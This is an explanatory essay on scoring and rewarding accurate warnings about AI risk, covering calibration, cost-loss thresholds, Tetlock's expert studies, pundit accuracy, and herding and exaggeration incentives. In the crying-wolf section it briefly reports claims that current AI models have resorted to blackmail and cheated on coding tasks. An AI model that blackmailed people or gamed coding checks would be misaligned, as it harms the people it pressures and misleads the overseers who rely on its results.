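# How to reward accurate warnings about AI risk: scoring rules, track records and forecasting tournaments

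## How a sound warning differs from alarmism and from following the consensus

A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that some harm is likely enough to justify action, even if it probably won't happen. Company researchers, academics and campaigners now issue such warnings about harms ranging from disinformation to human extinction, and governments, firms and the public have to decide which to take seriously. Much of the theory of how to judge warnings comes from statisticians and from meteorologists, who were writing about the value of weather warnings by 1922. Forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for future events and are scored afterwards, have since added evidence about who forecasts well.

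An *informed dissenter* departs from the prevailing view because of real information. An *alarmist* gives high probabilities of harm regardless of the evidence. A *consensus follower* repeats the prevailing view. Nobody fits one type all the time, and someone who knows a great deal about software security may be an alarmist about jobs. A good scheme rewards the informed dissenter, but this is difficult because the dissenter resembles the alarmist before the event and looks less wise than the consensus follower if nothing happens.

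On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox tweeted that the Covid-19 outbreak would not become a deadly pandemic. A week later Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, wrote that nobody knew enough to be reassuring and that deaths might reach the tens of thousands. According to Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Piper admitted in March that she had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but had held back in print because she did not want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials. Her published warning was therefore closer to the consensus than her private one. People remember this case because the disaster came, so a collection of such cases would make everyone who ever predicted a plague look more accurate than they were.

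### Calibration and discrimination

A *probability forecast* is the probability someone gives an event, such as a 5% chance that a given AI model causes a serious security breach within a year of its release. The *base rate* is how often similar events have happened. If 5 of the last 100 comparable releases led to a breach, the base rate is 5%. The *consensus forecast* is the median or average of a group's probabilities, or a market price. If five analysts give 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 30%, the median is 2% and the average is 7.8%, so the scheme's organizers must choose which to use in advance.

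*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Forecast verification*, an online guide to judging forecasts, lists both among nine attributes of forecast quality, though it calls calibration "reliability". It also notes that a forecaster can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated.

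An invented example shows why a scheme needs both. Suppose a company has 100 releases, of which 20 are risky. Four of the risky releases would cause a breach, as would 1 of the other 80, but only a person with good information can tell the two groups apart. The company can prevent a breach by spending 1 unit on a release, and it loses 10 units from each breach it fails to prevent. It spends the money whenever the forecast chance of a breach is above 10%.

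| Forecaster | Forecast for the 20 risky releases | Forecast for the other 80 | Breaches expected (5 happened) | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus follower | 5% | 5% | 5 | 50 |
| Alarmist | 60% | 60% | 60 | 100 |
| Informed dissenter | 20% | 1.25% | 5 | 30 |

The consensus follower is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The company never acts on those forecasts and suffers all five breaches. The alarmist has neither quality, and the company pays to protect all 100 releases. With the informed dissenter, it protects 20 releases and suffers one breach. A forecaster who gave 80% to the risky releases and 40% to the rest would be far too high, but would sort the releases as well as the informed dissenter does. A reader who knew this forecaster's habits could adjust the numbers downwards. Adjusting the alarmist's numbers would not help in the same way, because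 they don't separate the risky releases from the rest.

If each breach cost 100 units instead of 10, protecting a release would be worthwhile at any breach probability above 1%. All three forecasters would prompt the company to protect every release, at the same total cost of 100 units. So when the possible loss is very large compared with the base rate, an alarmist and an informed dissenter can give the same practical advice, which is one reason people confuse them.

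### Why one outcome settles little

Suppose the consensus gives a harm a 1% chance, an informed dissenter gives it 5% and an alarmist gives it 60%. The consensus forecast will be closest if the harm does not occur and the alarmist's will be closest if it does, so the informed dissenter comes second either way. A forecast that lies between two others can never be the closest on a single event, however good the information behind it.

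Repeated events do separate the three forecasters, but at very different speeds. After each outcome, a listener can compare the probabilities they gave it. The alarmist gave each quiet outcome 40% and the consensus follower gave it 99%. If a listener trusts them equally at first and four independent harms of this kind fail to occur, the odds on the alarmist against the consensus follower should fall below 1 to 30. The informed dissenter gave each quiet outcome 95%, so the same odds for the dissenter take 73 quiet outcomes in a row to fall to 1 to 20. A single occurrence of the harm would multiply the dissenter's odds by five.

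In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander applies the same reasoning to warnings that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine one more type of arms. He compares the theory that each new weapon carries a 2% chance of escalation with the theory that it carries none. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely and sees three deliveries pass without escalation should still give the 2% theory a 48.5% chance of being right. Trust should therefore fall slowly in a person who put the chance of escalation at 2%, but collapse in a person who put it at 98%.

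It takes a long time to judge how reliable someone's forecasts of rare events are. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) makes this point about elections, which happen every four years. Human extinction can happen only once, so a track record for someone who warns of it has to come from smaller and more frequent events.

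### When a warning is worth making

The standard rule for when to warn compares the cost of acting with the expected loss from not acting. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Let C be what the villagers lose by running up the hill, L the value of the sheep a wolf would take, and p the probability of a wolf. If the boy stays silent, the village can expect to lose p × L. If he cries out and the villagers come, it loses C. He should therefore cry out whenever p is greater than C/L. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10, C is $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, L is $600, so the threshold is 10%. If the boy followed this rule with reliable probabilities, up to 90% of his alarms might be false, and he would still be serving the village well. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give users of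 European weather forecasts the same rule.

The threshold for acting is lower when the harm is more serious. If acting costs 1 unit and the disaster would cost 100, the threshold is 1%. Suppose the true probability is 5%. On average, nineteen out of twenty such warnings will be followed by no disaster, even if nobody acts. Acting on all twenty still costs 20 units, compared with an average loss of 100 from ignoring them.

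This arithmetic holds only if acting prevents the whole loss and everyone has the same ratio of loss to cost. If acting prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2%, which matters for AI because the proposed remedies are often untested. If the shepherd stands to lose a hundred times what an alarm costs him, but his neighbours stand to lose only ten times what it costs them, he will raise the alarm at probabilities too low to justify their getting up. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should publish the probability and leave the decision to those who bear the costs.

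The rule also does not license an unlimited number of alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the condition under which heeding a warner beats never acting. Let H be the share of real disasters that the person warns of, F the share of non-disasters that he or she also warns of, s the base rate and r the ratio C/L. Heeding the warnings pays only if

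H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s].

With a threshold of 1% and a base rate of one in a thousand, the right-hand side is about 10, so a forecaster must be about ten times as likely to raise the alarm before a disaster as when none follows. An alarmist, who warns regardless, has H equal to F and a ratio of 1, and so fails. An alarmist would pass only if the loss were so large that the threshold C/L fell below the base rate, and then acting every time would be worthwhile without a forecaster. However, Stephenson argues that people who care more about avoiding a ruinous total than about the average should tolerate more false alarms. In his example, which uses a hazard like freezing days, the best false-alarm rate rises from 8% to 23%.

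In a 2026 essay on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI-risk researcher Katja Grace notes that the boy in the fable lied, but people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. She argues that because warnings concern fairly bad events, they are worth making while the probability is still low, so most good warnings should not come true. If a wolf does a hundred times more damage than an alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth accepting to stop it. Yet people who see real dangers in AI fear that they have only one chance to speak. This fear fits the findings of *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), which reports ten studies of reluctance to warn.

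Grace points out that if a warning never counts against the person who gave it when the harm doesn't happen, an alarmist can raise "arbitrarily many alarms" and always say the chance was small. She proposes collecting rich track records of what a person or a movement has predicted, and scoring them well. That seems right. Under Stephenson's condition, Grace's ninety-nine false alarms are fair only if about one alarm in a hundred is real, and only a record can show whether that is so. Grace does not say how to build such a record.

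### The charge of crying wolf

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, moderated the DealBook Summit panel *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). He said people who campaign for AI safety had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, said on the same panel that people had once feared trains and electricity would end the world too.

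A month later, a writer who shares the worry about AI informally tested both claims in an essay. To check Guo's claim, the writer looked at past fears of technology and found doctors who had feared "railway madness" and New Yorkers who had good reason to fear overhead wires, but nobody credible who expected trains or electricity to end the world. To check Roose's claim, the writer looked for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false. Five published accusations of crying wolf cited no such prediction. The best-known public appeals, including the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, gave no date for disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot fail before 2043.

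The writer then asked on Twitter for counterexamples and judged that none of the replies met the standard. The nearest was a report that the protest group StopAI had once claimed a risk of extinction from any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, a level existing models had already passed. The writer could not confirm the report but thought it likely. Other replies pointed to calls for strict regulation at similar levels, which the writer classed as proposals rather than predictions. That distinction is only partly right, because by the cost-loss rule, anyone who demands a costly precaution implies that the danger is probable enough to justify it, and a stricter demand implies a higher probability.

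Alexander defends such thresholds with the example of a doctor who advises a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. Each dose proves harmless, so the patient stops listening and dies after taking 1,000 mg. The comparison suits hazards whose probability rises towards certainty, as it does with drugs, which are all toxic at some dose. The critics dispute whether AI becomes catastrophic at some level of ability, but Alexander needs only the weaker claim that AI will eventually be able to do serious damage.

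The search is thin evidence. The writer, who thought superintelligence within ten years more likely than not, set the standard of proof and judged the replies. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer already. The essay also ends by advising that fewer and vaguer forecasts would leave the movement less exposed to the charge of crying wolf. This may be sound public relations, but it would make any later search harder and remove the evidence people need to tell an informed dissenter from an alarmist.

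Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The critics have a stake in the matter because they founded Mechanize, a company whose work, they report, others accuse of endangering the world. They ask for testable predictions about earlier systems, not proof from a superintelligence that nobody has built, and call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" without such predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite misbehaviour in current models, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of alien drives, but the critics reply that humans behave this way too. In this exchange, neither side points to a forecast it wrote down beforehand. Defenders of the book answer that some dangers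 may appear only in very capable systems. That may explain the lack of a direct test, but it does not excuse the lack of indirect ones.

Vagueness also hurts the people who give the warnings. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) lists predictions of lost jobs and lost control over AI and declares that none has come true, though most had no deadline. A warning without a deadline cannot fail, but its author also has no date to point to when a critic says it has.

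A warning with a date is easier to check, but the outcome may not settle the argument. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reproduces the post and rejects the fear behind it. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, predicts that if humanity is still here in ten years, the people who said 10% will claim they were "90 percent right". That claim would be wrong, because survival would count slightly against them. Someone who began by giving equal credence to forecasts of 10% and 0.1% should then favour the 0.1% forecast by about 53 to 47. Mueller is right, however, that one decade without catastrophe would refute almost nothing,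 and Hubinger's forecast is also hard to score because "more than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%. But Mueller's own evidence is a series of failed prophecies of war and collapse, and a list of failures alone cannot show how often such warnings fail.

To improve on this exchange, people would need to word each warning so that a stranger could judge whether it came true, score its probability, and compare that probability with the consensus forecast. They would also need to reward the forecasters who added information, judge each person on their whole record, and decide how to respond before the outcome is known.

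## What publicity and careers reward in forecasters

Any scheme that rewards accurate warnings has to compete with the audiences, jobs and speaking fees that forecasters already win. Most of the evidence on how these rewards work comes from politics, sport and finance, where people make many predictions and find out fairly soon whether they were right.

### Political experts against simple rules

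The best-known study is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over about two decades, he asked 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events, both inside and outside their specialties. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) count 82,361 forecasts by 2003, while the Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, counts 28,000. Both figures probably describe the same data, with the larger one counting each probability separately, because a typical question asked for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as "better", "same" and "worse".

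On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists scores from the book on a scale where the average expert gets 0 and higher is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts with one big theory ("hedgehogs") | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Experts who draw on many ideas ("foxes") | 0.015 |
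| Cautious extension of recent trends | 0.035 |
| Statistical models of past values | 0.070 |

The statistical models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. On average they accounted for 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to account for more than 20%. Tschoegl and Armstrong's conclusion that neither foxes nor hedgehogs beat simple rules is true of rules that extend recent trends. But two cruder rules, which only repeated how often each outcome had happened in the recent past, scored −0.025 and −0.045, below the average expert.

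Style of thinking affected accuracy, but education, years of experience and access to classified information made no measurable difference. Tetlock divided thinkers into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog interprets the world through a favourite theory and is confident in it, while a fox combines many sources and tolerates doubt. Hedgehogs forecast worse in their own fields than outside them, and hedgehogs with extreme political views did far worse than moderate ones.

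Famous experts also forecast slightly worse than obscure ones. Tetlock's explanation is that a guest who is sure of one big idea makes good television, especially opposite someone who is sure of the contrary, while two guests who draw on many ideas would bore viewers with qualifications. We can't tell from the data whether confident people become famous or fame makes people confident. Either way, giving extra weight to famous experts would probably make a scheme slightly less accurate, and giving extra weight to degrees or seniority would not make it more accurate.

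The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, objects that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions he called dumb, which experts would have answered well. He also grouped the possible answers into reasonable categories, so guessers could not choose absurd ones. The study's only major test of laypeople used psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. Tetlock's results therefore suggest only that credentials add little on questions that informed people find hard, a narrower conclusion than many readers draw. They do not suggest that the general public could replace the experts.

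Quirk (2010), in *The trouble with experts*, agrees that Tetlock underrates expert opinion, and puts much of the blame on politicians, who seize on the most extreme experts. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), who builds forecasting models himself, argues in *Judging Judgment* that some such models have beaten both the experts and rival models on difficult events. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reply in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). They want a neutral referee, scoring rules fixed in advance and a harder benchmark. An average of many forecasts often beats 80% or more of the people who made them, so beating most individual experts proves less than it seems to. A fair test of someone who issues warnings also compares them with the consensus forecast, which few people beat.

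Tetlock has also qualified his findings, conceding with Gardner that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate number of "grand slam" successes, because when something surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. Hedgehogs also have a high rate of false positives, and Tetlock and Gardner call it a value judgement whether the hits justify the false alarms. How bad it is to miss a disaster is partly a matter of values, but Stephenson's condition also requires a forecaster to raise the alarm more often before disasters than at other times, and that can be checked against the forecaster's record. In a later interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community had shown that organisers can spot and cultivate talent.

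Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a different defence of hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and noticed that fund managers wanted a sense of the range as well as a best guess. He and Armstrong suggest talking to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then taking the average and spread of their forecasts. A hedgehog who moved towards the consensus would be useless for this purpose. The method works for growth rates because optimists and pessimists roughly cancel out, but they can't do so for a rare harm. If the consensus forecast is 2%, an optimist can go at most 2 points lower, while an alarmist can say 60%.

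### Pundits in the media

Donaldson, Doubleday and three fellow students at Hamilton College studied predictions that public figures had volunteered, whereas Tetlock chose the questions his experts answered. Their paper, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), covers 472 testable predictions from a sample of newspaper columns and Sunday television appearances by 26 columnists, politicians and officials between September 2007 and December 2008. The students rated the wording of each prediction from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 ("will absolutely happen") and checked the outcomes. Each person's score was the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman, an economist and *New York Times* columnist, came top with 8.2, from 15 right predictions, 1 wrong and 1 hedged.

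Six of the 26 pundits did significantly better than a coin flip and four did significantly worse. The students couldn't tell whether the other 16 were better or worse. Hamilton College's press release, *pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, instead gives nine better, two worse and 14 unclear, which adds up to only 25.

A coin flip is a poor benchmark because the predictions were not equally hard. One columnist earned a point for predicting that many American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time. The students also counted hedged predictions as failures when they compared people with the coin. David Brooks, another *New York Times* columnist, had 13 right, 2 wrong and 4 hedged, and narrowly missed the students' standard. On the 15 predictions where he committed himself, a coin would do as well about once in 270 attempts. Scoring warnings this way would penalise people for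 admitting doubt. The study also covered a short period with one election, which the Democrats won. Liberals scored better than conservatives even after the students removed predictions about that election, but the students hesitated to generalise.

The pundits in the Hamilton sample mostly said "will" or "won't" and seldom "probably". Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, asked whether audiences reward such certainty. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected every tweet that mentioned a team or its city, more than a billion tweets, and used software that searched for sentence patterns to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They counted a tweet as confident if it said one team would "destroy" another, but not if it said "beat". They classed people who claimed expertise in sport as professionals if their accounts were verified and as amateurs if not.

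After adjusting for each account's age and activity, Smith and Wooten estimated that a professional who predicted every game correctly would be 3.5% more popular, while one who was always confident would be almost 17% more popular. For amateurs, the gains were 7% and almost 20%. Amateurs have no network or editor telling them how to talk, so Smith and Wooten conclude that audiences want confidence for its own sake. According to *for pundits its better to be confident* (2013), a news report on the study, professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%.

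These estimates probably exaggerate the gap between the rewards for accuracy and confidence. Playoff games are hard to call and most accounts made few predictions. ESPN's main account made 27, so its accuracy of 41% was largely luck. When accuracy depends mostly on luck, the estimated reward for skill shrinks towards zero. Confidence is a habit of speech and easier to measure, so its estimated reward shrinks less. The word "destroy" also describes the margin of victory more than its probability. Accounts had gained many of their followers before the playoffs began, so the study shows what popular accounts have in common, which may not be what made them popular.

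In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. People who were confident about a particular headline were more often right about it, while people with high confidence in their general ability were more often wrong. Judging headlines isn't forecasting, but the result suggests asking forecasters for a probability on each question and ignoring how confident they seem in general.

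The pattern on Twitter also appears where bad advice costs followers money. Researchers who scored financial influencers on a social media platform estimated that 56% gave advice that lost 2.3% a month after adjusting for risk. These influencers had more followers than the skilled ones.

Language models have made it much easier to score commentators. In 2025 a developer built a system that transcribed episodes of the business podcast *All-In*, extracted the hosts' predictions, searched the web and graded each one as right, wrong, ambiguous or too early to judge. Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. Two models from different companies, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, agreed on 89% of the verdicts of right or wrong, though both could be mistaken when they agreed. One host appeared to improve from 40% in 2020 to 68% in 2025. Some of that may come from timing, because the system could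 grade 2025 predictions only if they were settled quickly, and these may be easier. Like the Hamilton students, the developer compared hosts with a coin and had no probabilities to score. Software can now process everything a commentator says, but judging how difficult each prediction was remains a harder problem.

### Why a spectacular success can be a bad sign

People remember the forecaster who predicted the crash, but Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement. They derive this from a formal model and support it with two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists.

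Extreme outcomes are rare, so most signs of one are false. A forecaster who sees such a sign should move only part of the way from the usual outcome towards what the sign suggests. A forecaster who overreacts goes the whole way, and so predicts many more extreme events, including more of those that happen.

As an invented example, suppose inflation averages 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point, so that it goes above 5% about one year in 44. Two forecasters each have evidence with a typical error of 1 point. The careful one gives equal weight to the evidence and the long-run average, so when the evidence points to 6%, she forecasts 4.5%. The overreactor forecasts 6%. A third forecaster is as careful as the first but has better evidence, with a typical error of a quarter of a point.

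| Forecaster | Share of years above 5% that he or she predicts | Share of forecasts above 5% that come true | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, ordinary evidence | 6% | 61% | 0.56 points |
| Overreactor, ordinary evidence | 64% | 18% | 0.80 points |
| Careful, excellent evidence | 71% | 82% | 0.19 points |

The overreactor correctly predicts ten times as many extreme years as the careful forecaster with the same evidence, but has a larger average error. If the profession has equal numbers of each type, someone who correctly predicts an extreme year is ten times as likely to be an overreactor as a careful forecaster.

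The economists' forecasts fit this account. Denrell and Fang used three years of predictions of interest rates and inflation, and counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record overall, Denrell says in the *Harvard Business Review* interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Forecasters who were more successful at predicting extreme events tended to have larger average errors (a correlation of 0.53). In the experiments too, people who made wild but successful predictions were on average the worst predictors.

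One winner, the economist Sung Won Sohn, foresaw high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all". The example above shows that this is too strong if some forecasters have excellent evidence. They also predict most of the extreme years, so a correct bold prediction could come from one of them or from an overreactor. The two differ in the share of their bold predictions that fail. Denrell and Fang's data suggest that few forecasters of interest rates and inflation had such evidence between 2002 and 2005, but three fairly calm years can't show that nobody has it about other subjects or in a crisis. Scoring people only on the disasters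 that happened would not fix the problem, and is a mistake known as the forecaster's dilemma.

NYU Stern, Fang's university, warns in its research summary *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks". The company in the previous section, with its 100 software releases, could make the same mistake. If it counted a breach as predicted whenever a forecaster had given it more than a 50% chance, the alarmist would have predicted all five breaches. The informed dissenter, who gave the risky releases a 20% chance, would have predicted none, despite saving the company the most money.

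### Why careers can reward agreement

Overreaction may be an honest mistake, but forecasters also have reasons to publish forecasts that differ from what they believe. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why a manager might copy another manager's decision even when his own information favors a different one. The same argument applies to forecasts.

Suppose a regulator asks two analysts, first Ana and then Ben, whether an AI system will cause a serious incident. Everyone starts out thinking the chance is 50%. Half of all analysts are skilled, but nobody, including the analysts themselves, knows which. Skilled analysts all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. Unskilled analysts see evidence no better than a coin toss. Ana says there will be an incident, but Ben's evidence points the other way. Ben has no reason to think he is more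 skilled than Ana, so the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he still thinks the chance is 50%.

When the outcome is known, the regulator works out how likely it is that Ben is skilled, on the assumption that he reported honestly:

| Ben's report | If Ana was right | If Ana was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Ana | 65% | 46% |
| Ben disagreed with Ana | 13% | 53% |

If Ben agrees with Ana, his expected reputation is about 56%, compared with 33% if he disagrees. Disagreeing would be better for his reputation only if he were at least 88% sure that she was wrong.

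Ben copies Ana because skilled analysts see the same evidence and so never contradict each other. If the two disagree, at least one of them must be unskilled, but if they make the same mistake, they may both be skilled and have seen the same misleading evidence. Ben would gain nothing by copying if skilled analysts made their mistakes independently. The regulator may eventually realise that Ben copies, and his agreement then reveals nothing about his skill. His reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than he can expect from dissent. Everyone who speaks after him faces the same choice, so a unanimous panel of ten may provide no more information than Ana alone.

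People can herd in this sense without being cowardly. Kelsey Piper's decision not to get ahead of health officials in early 2020 looks much like Ben's choice, because a reporter who shared the officials' error would have been wrong along with many others.

A forecaster who has nobody to copy may still move towards the conventional answer, hoping to look better informed. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) model this in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, drawing on earlier work by two of them. Suppose growth is usually 2%, a forecaster's evidence points to 6%, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 4%, and readers who know how she works can infer that her evidence pointed to 6%. Since she expects growth of 4%, she expects that evidence to look 2 points too high. If she publishes 3% instead, readers who take it as honest will infer that her evidence pointed to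 4%, which is the growth she expects.

This trick works only while readers trust her. Once they expect it, they correct for it, and she can no longer give an exact number that they will believe. In the resulting equilibrium, forecasts are unbiased but imprecise. A forecaster might credibly say that growth will be "above average" but nothing more precise. Some of the vagueness in expert warnings may come from this rather than from a wish to escape blame.

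In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani ran a laboratory experiment on reporters who want to appear well informed. Some participants reported on an uncertain state of the world, and evaluators judged how well informed they were by comparing their reports with the truth. Reporters were more truthful when there was more uncertainty about the state and when evaluators assumed that they were honest. This is a problem for warnings about rare harms, because when almost everyone expects nothing to happen, there is little uncertainty about the outcome, and a reporter with contrary evidence has the most reason to keep quiet.

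### Why publicity can reward exaggeration

Publicity has the opposite effect, because it goes to the person who was right when others were wrong. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the attention they bring their employers when they are right. In the model, they publish different forecasts even when they all have the same information.

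Suppose 100 forecasters all believe the chance of a recession is 10%. Once the outcome is known, those who were right share 100 units of publicity equally. If all of them predict no recession, each can expect 0.9 units. A forecaster who switches to predicting a recession has a 10% chance of getting all 100 units, and so can expect 10. Forecasters keep switching until both predictions bring the same expected publicity, 1 unit each, which happens when 10 predict a recession and 90 do not.

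Suppose 100 forecasters all correctly believe that the chance of a recession is 10%, but 10 of them publicly predict one. If a recession comes, those 10 can say they saw it coming, though they knew nothing the other 90 didn't. The group still conveys the right probability, since 10% of its members predict a recession, but an audience that hears only the loudest forecaster won't learn it.

Forecasters with private evidence have a similar reason to overstate it. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, when only the most accurate forecaster wins a contest, forecasters publish numbers too far from the consensus, because a little further out they have fewer rivals to share the prize with. Formal prize contests create the same incentive.

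Laster and his colleagues tested their model on 20 years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a survey of professional economists. The consensus forecast was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. Those in industries that stood to gain more from publicity departed further.

### Which pressure wins

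Studies of real forecasters find both pressures, in different people. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon studied analysts who predict company profits. Brokerage firms were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate forecasts and, at the same level of accuracy, for bold forecasts. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, which fits these incentives.

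Owen Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists' published forecasts became more radical and less accurate as the economists grew older and better established. Established forecasters have less to fear from a mistake and more to gain from attention. This fits Tetlock's finding about fame, although Lamont's economists might also have become more stubborn with age.

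Distance from the consensus doesn't by itself show whether a forecaster is herding or exaggerating, since someone with no private information ought to stay close to it. In *Who Herds?* (2006), Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati devised a test that avoids this problem. Suppose the consensus forecast of a company's earnings is $2.00 a share and an analyst publishes $2.20. If $2.20 is her honest median estimate, the true figure should fall above and below it equally often. If she has moved towards the consensus, she privately expects more than $2.20, so the true figure will usually be higher. If she has exaggerated, she expects less, so it will usually be lower. On average, the true figure fell on the side of the forecast nearer the consensus, which means that analysts exaggerated in the direction of their private information.

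Bernhardt and his colleagues' result is compatible with that of Hong and his colleagues, because young analysts may exaggerate less than older ones and still exaggerate. The test can't distinguish motives, since an analyst who honestly overrates his evidence produces the same pattern as one who wants attention. Halperin and Mazlish find a similar pattern in surveys of economic expectations from 89 countries, where unusually high forecasts are too high and unusually low ones too low. They use averages of many people's forecasts, in which individual attempts to stand out should partly cancel, so honest overreaction probably explains some of the pattern.

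Herding should therefore dominate when an employer or a small profession decides someone's future, when one conspicuous mistake can end a career, and when others have already given their forecasts. Exaggeration should dominate when the public hands out the rewards and remembers only the successes. These pressures pull in opposite directions in the model of Marinovic and colleagues, and a forecaster who cares about both kinds of reward may end up anywhere between herding and exaggeration. Among people who warn about AI, a junior employee of a company or ministry resembles the young analyst, and an independent writer with a large following resembles the established economist. If both publish a probability of 5%, the employee may privately believe 10% and the writer 2%.

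The test in *Who Herds?* lets organisers measure these habits and correct for them if they have many numerical forecasts from each group and the outcomes to compare them with. Such forecasts are hard to get from well-known people. Gardner and Tetlock point out that a famous pundit has little to gain from a fair test. A poor result would damage the pundit's reputation, and even a good one would probably disappoint followers, since hardly anyone forecasts much better than an attentive reader or a simple rule. They expect such people to keep giving opinions and "never get pinned down". An open scheme will therefore attract mostly unknown forecasters who have a reputation to make. To include famous ones, organisers may have to score their past public statements, many of which are too vague to score.

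## Writing a warning so that it can be checked

Nobody can check the warning "AI will soon enable a catastrophic cyberattack". "Soon" could mean next year or some time in the next twenty, people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, and attackers already use AI for so many small jobs that it "enables" quite ordinary attacks. To turn the warning into a forecast, its author has to state five things:

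1. the event, described so closely that people on opposite sides of the argument would agree on whether it had happened
2. the date by which it has to happen
3. the probability, as a number
4. the source that will settle the question, and what happens if that source disappears
5. the assumption about what people will do in response to the danger

Many people would rather express a probability in words than as a number, but readers interpret the same words very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department reader took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anyone whose threshold for acting lay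 between those figures could not tell from the estimate whether to act.

A checkable version of the cyberattack warning might read as follows:

> We estimate a 7% chance that, by 31 December 2028, a single cyberattack that began after 1 January 2027 will have caused at least $10 billion in losses, and that AI agents will have done most of the work of breaking in or spreading. Three security specialists, whom we name today, will rule on this by 31 December 2029, using public reports from government agencies, insurers and victims. Our estimate takes into account whatever safeguards people adopt in the meantime.

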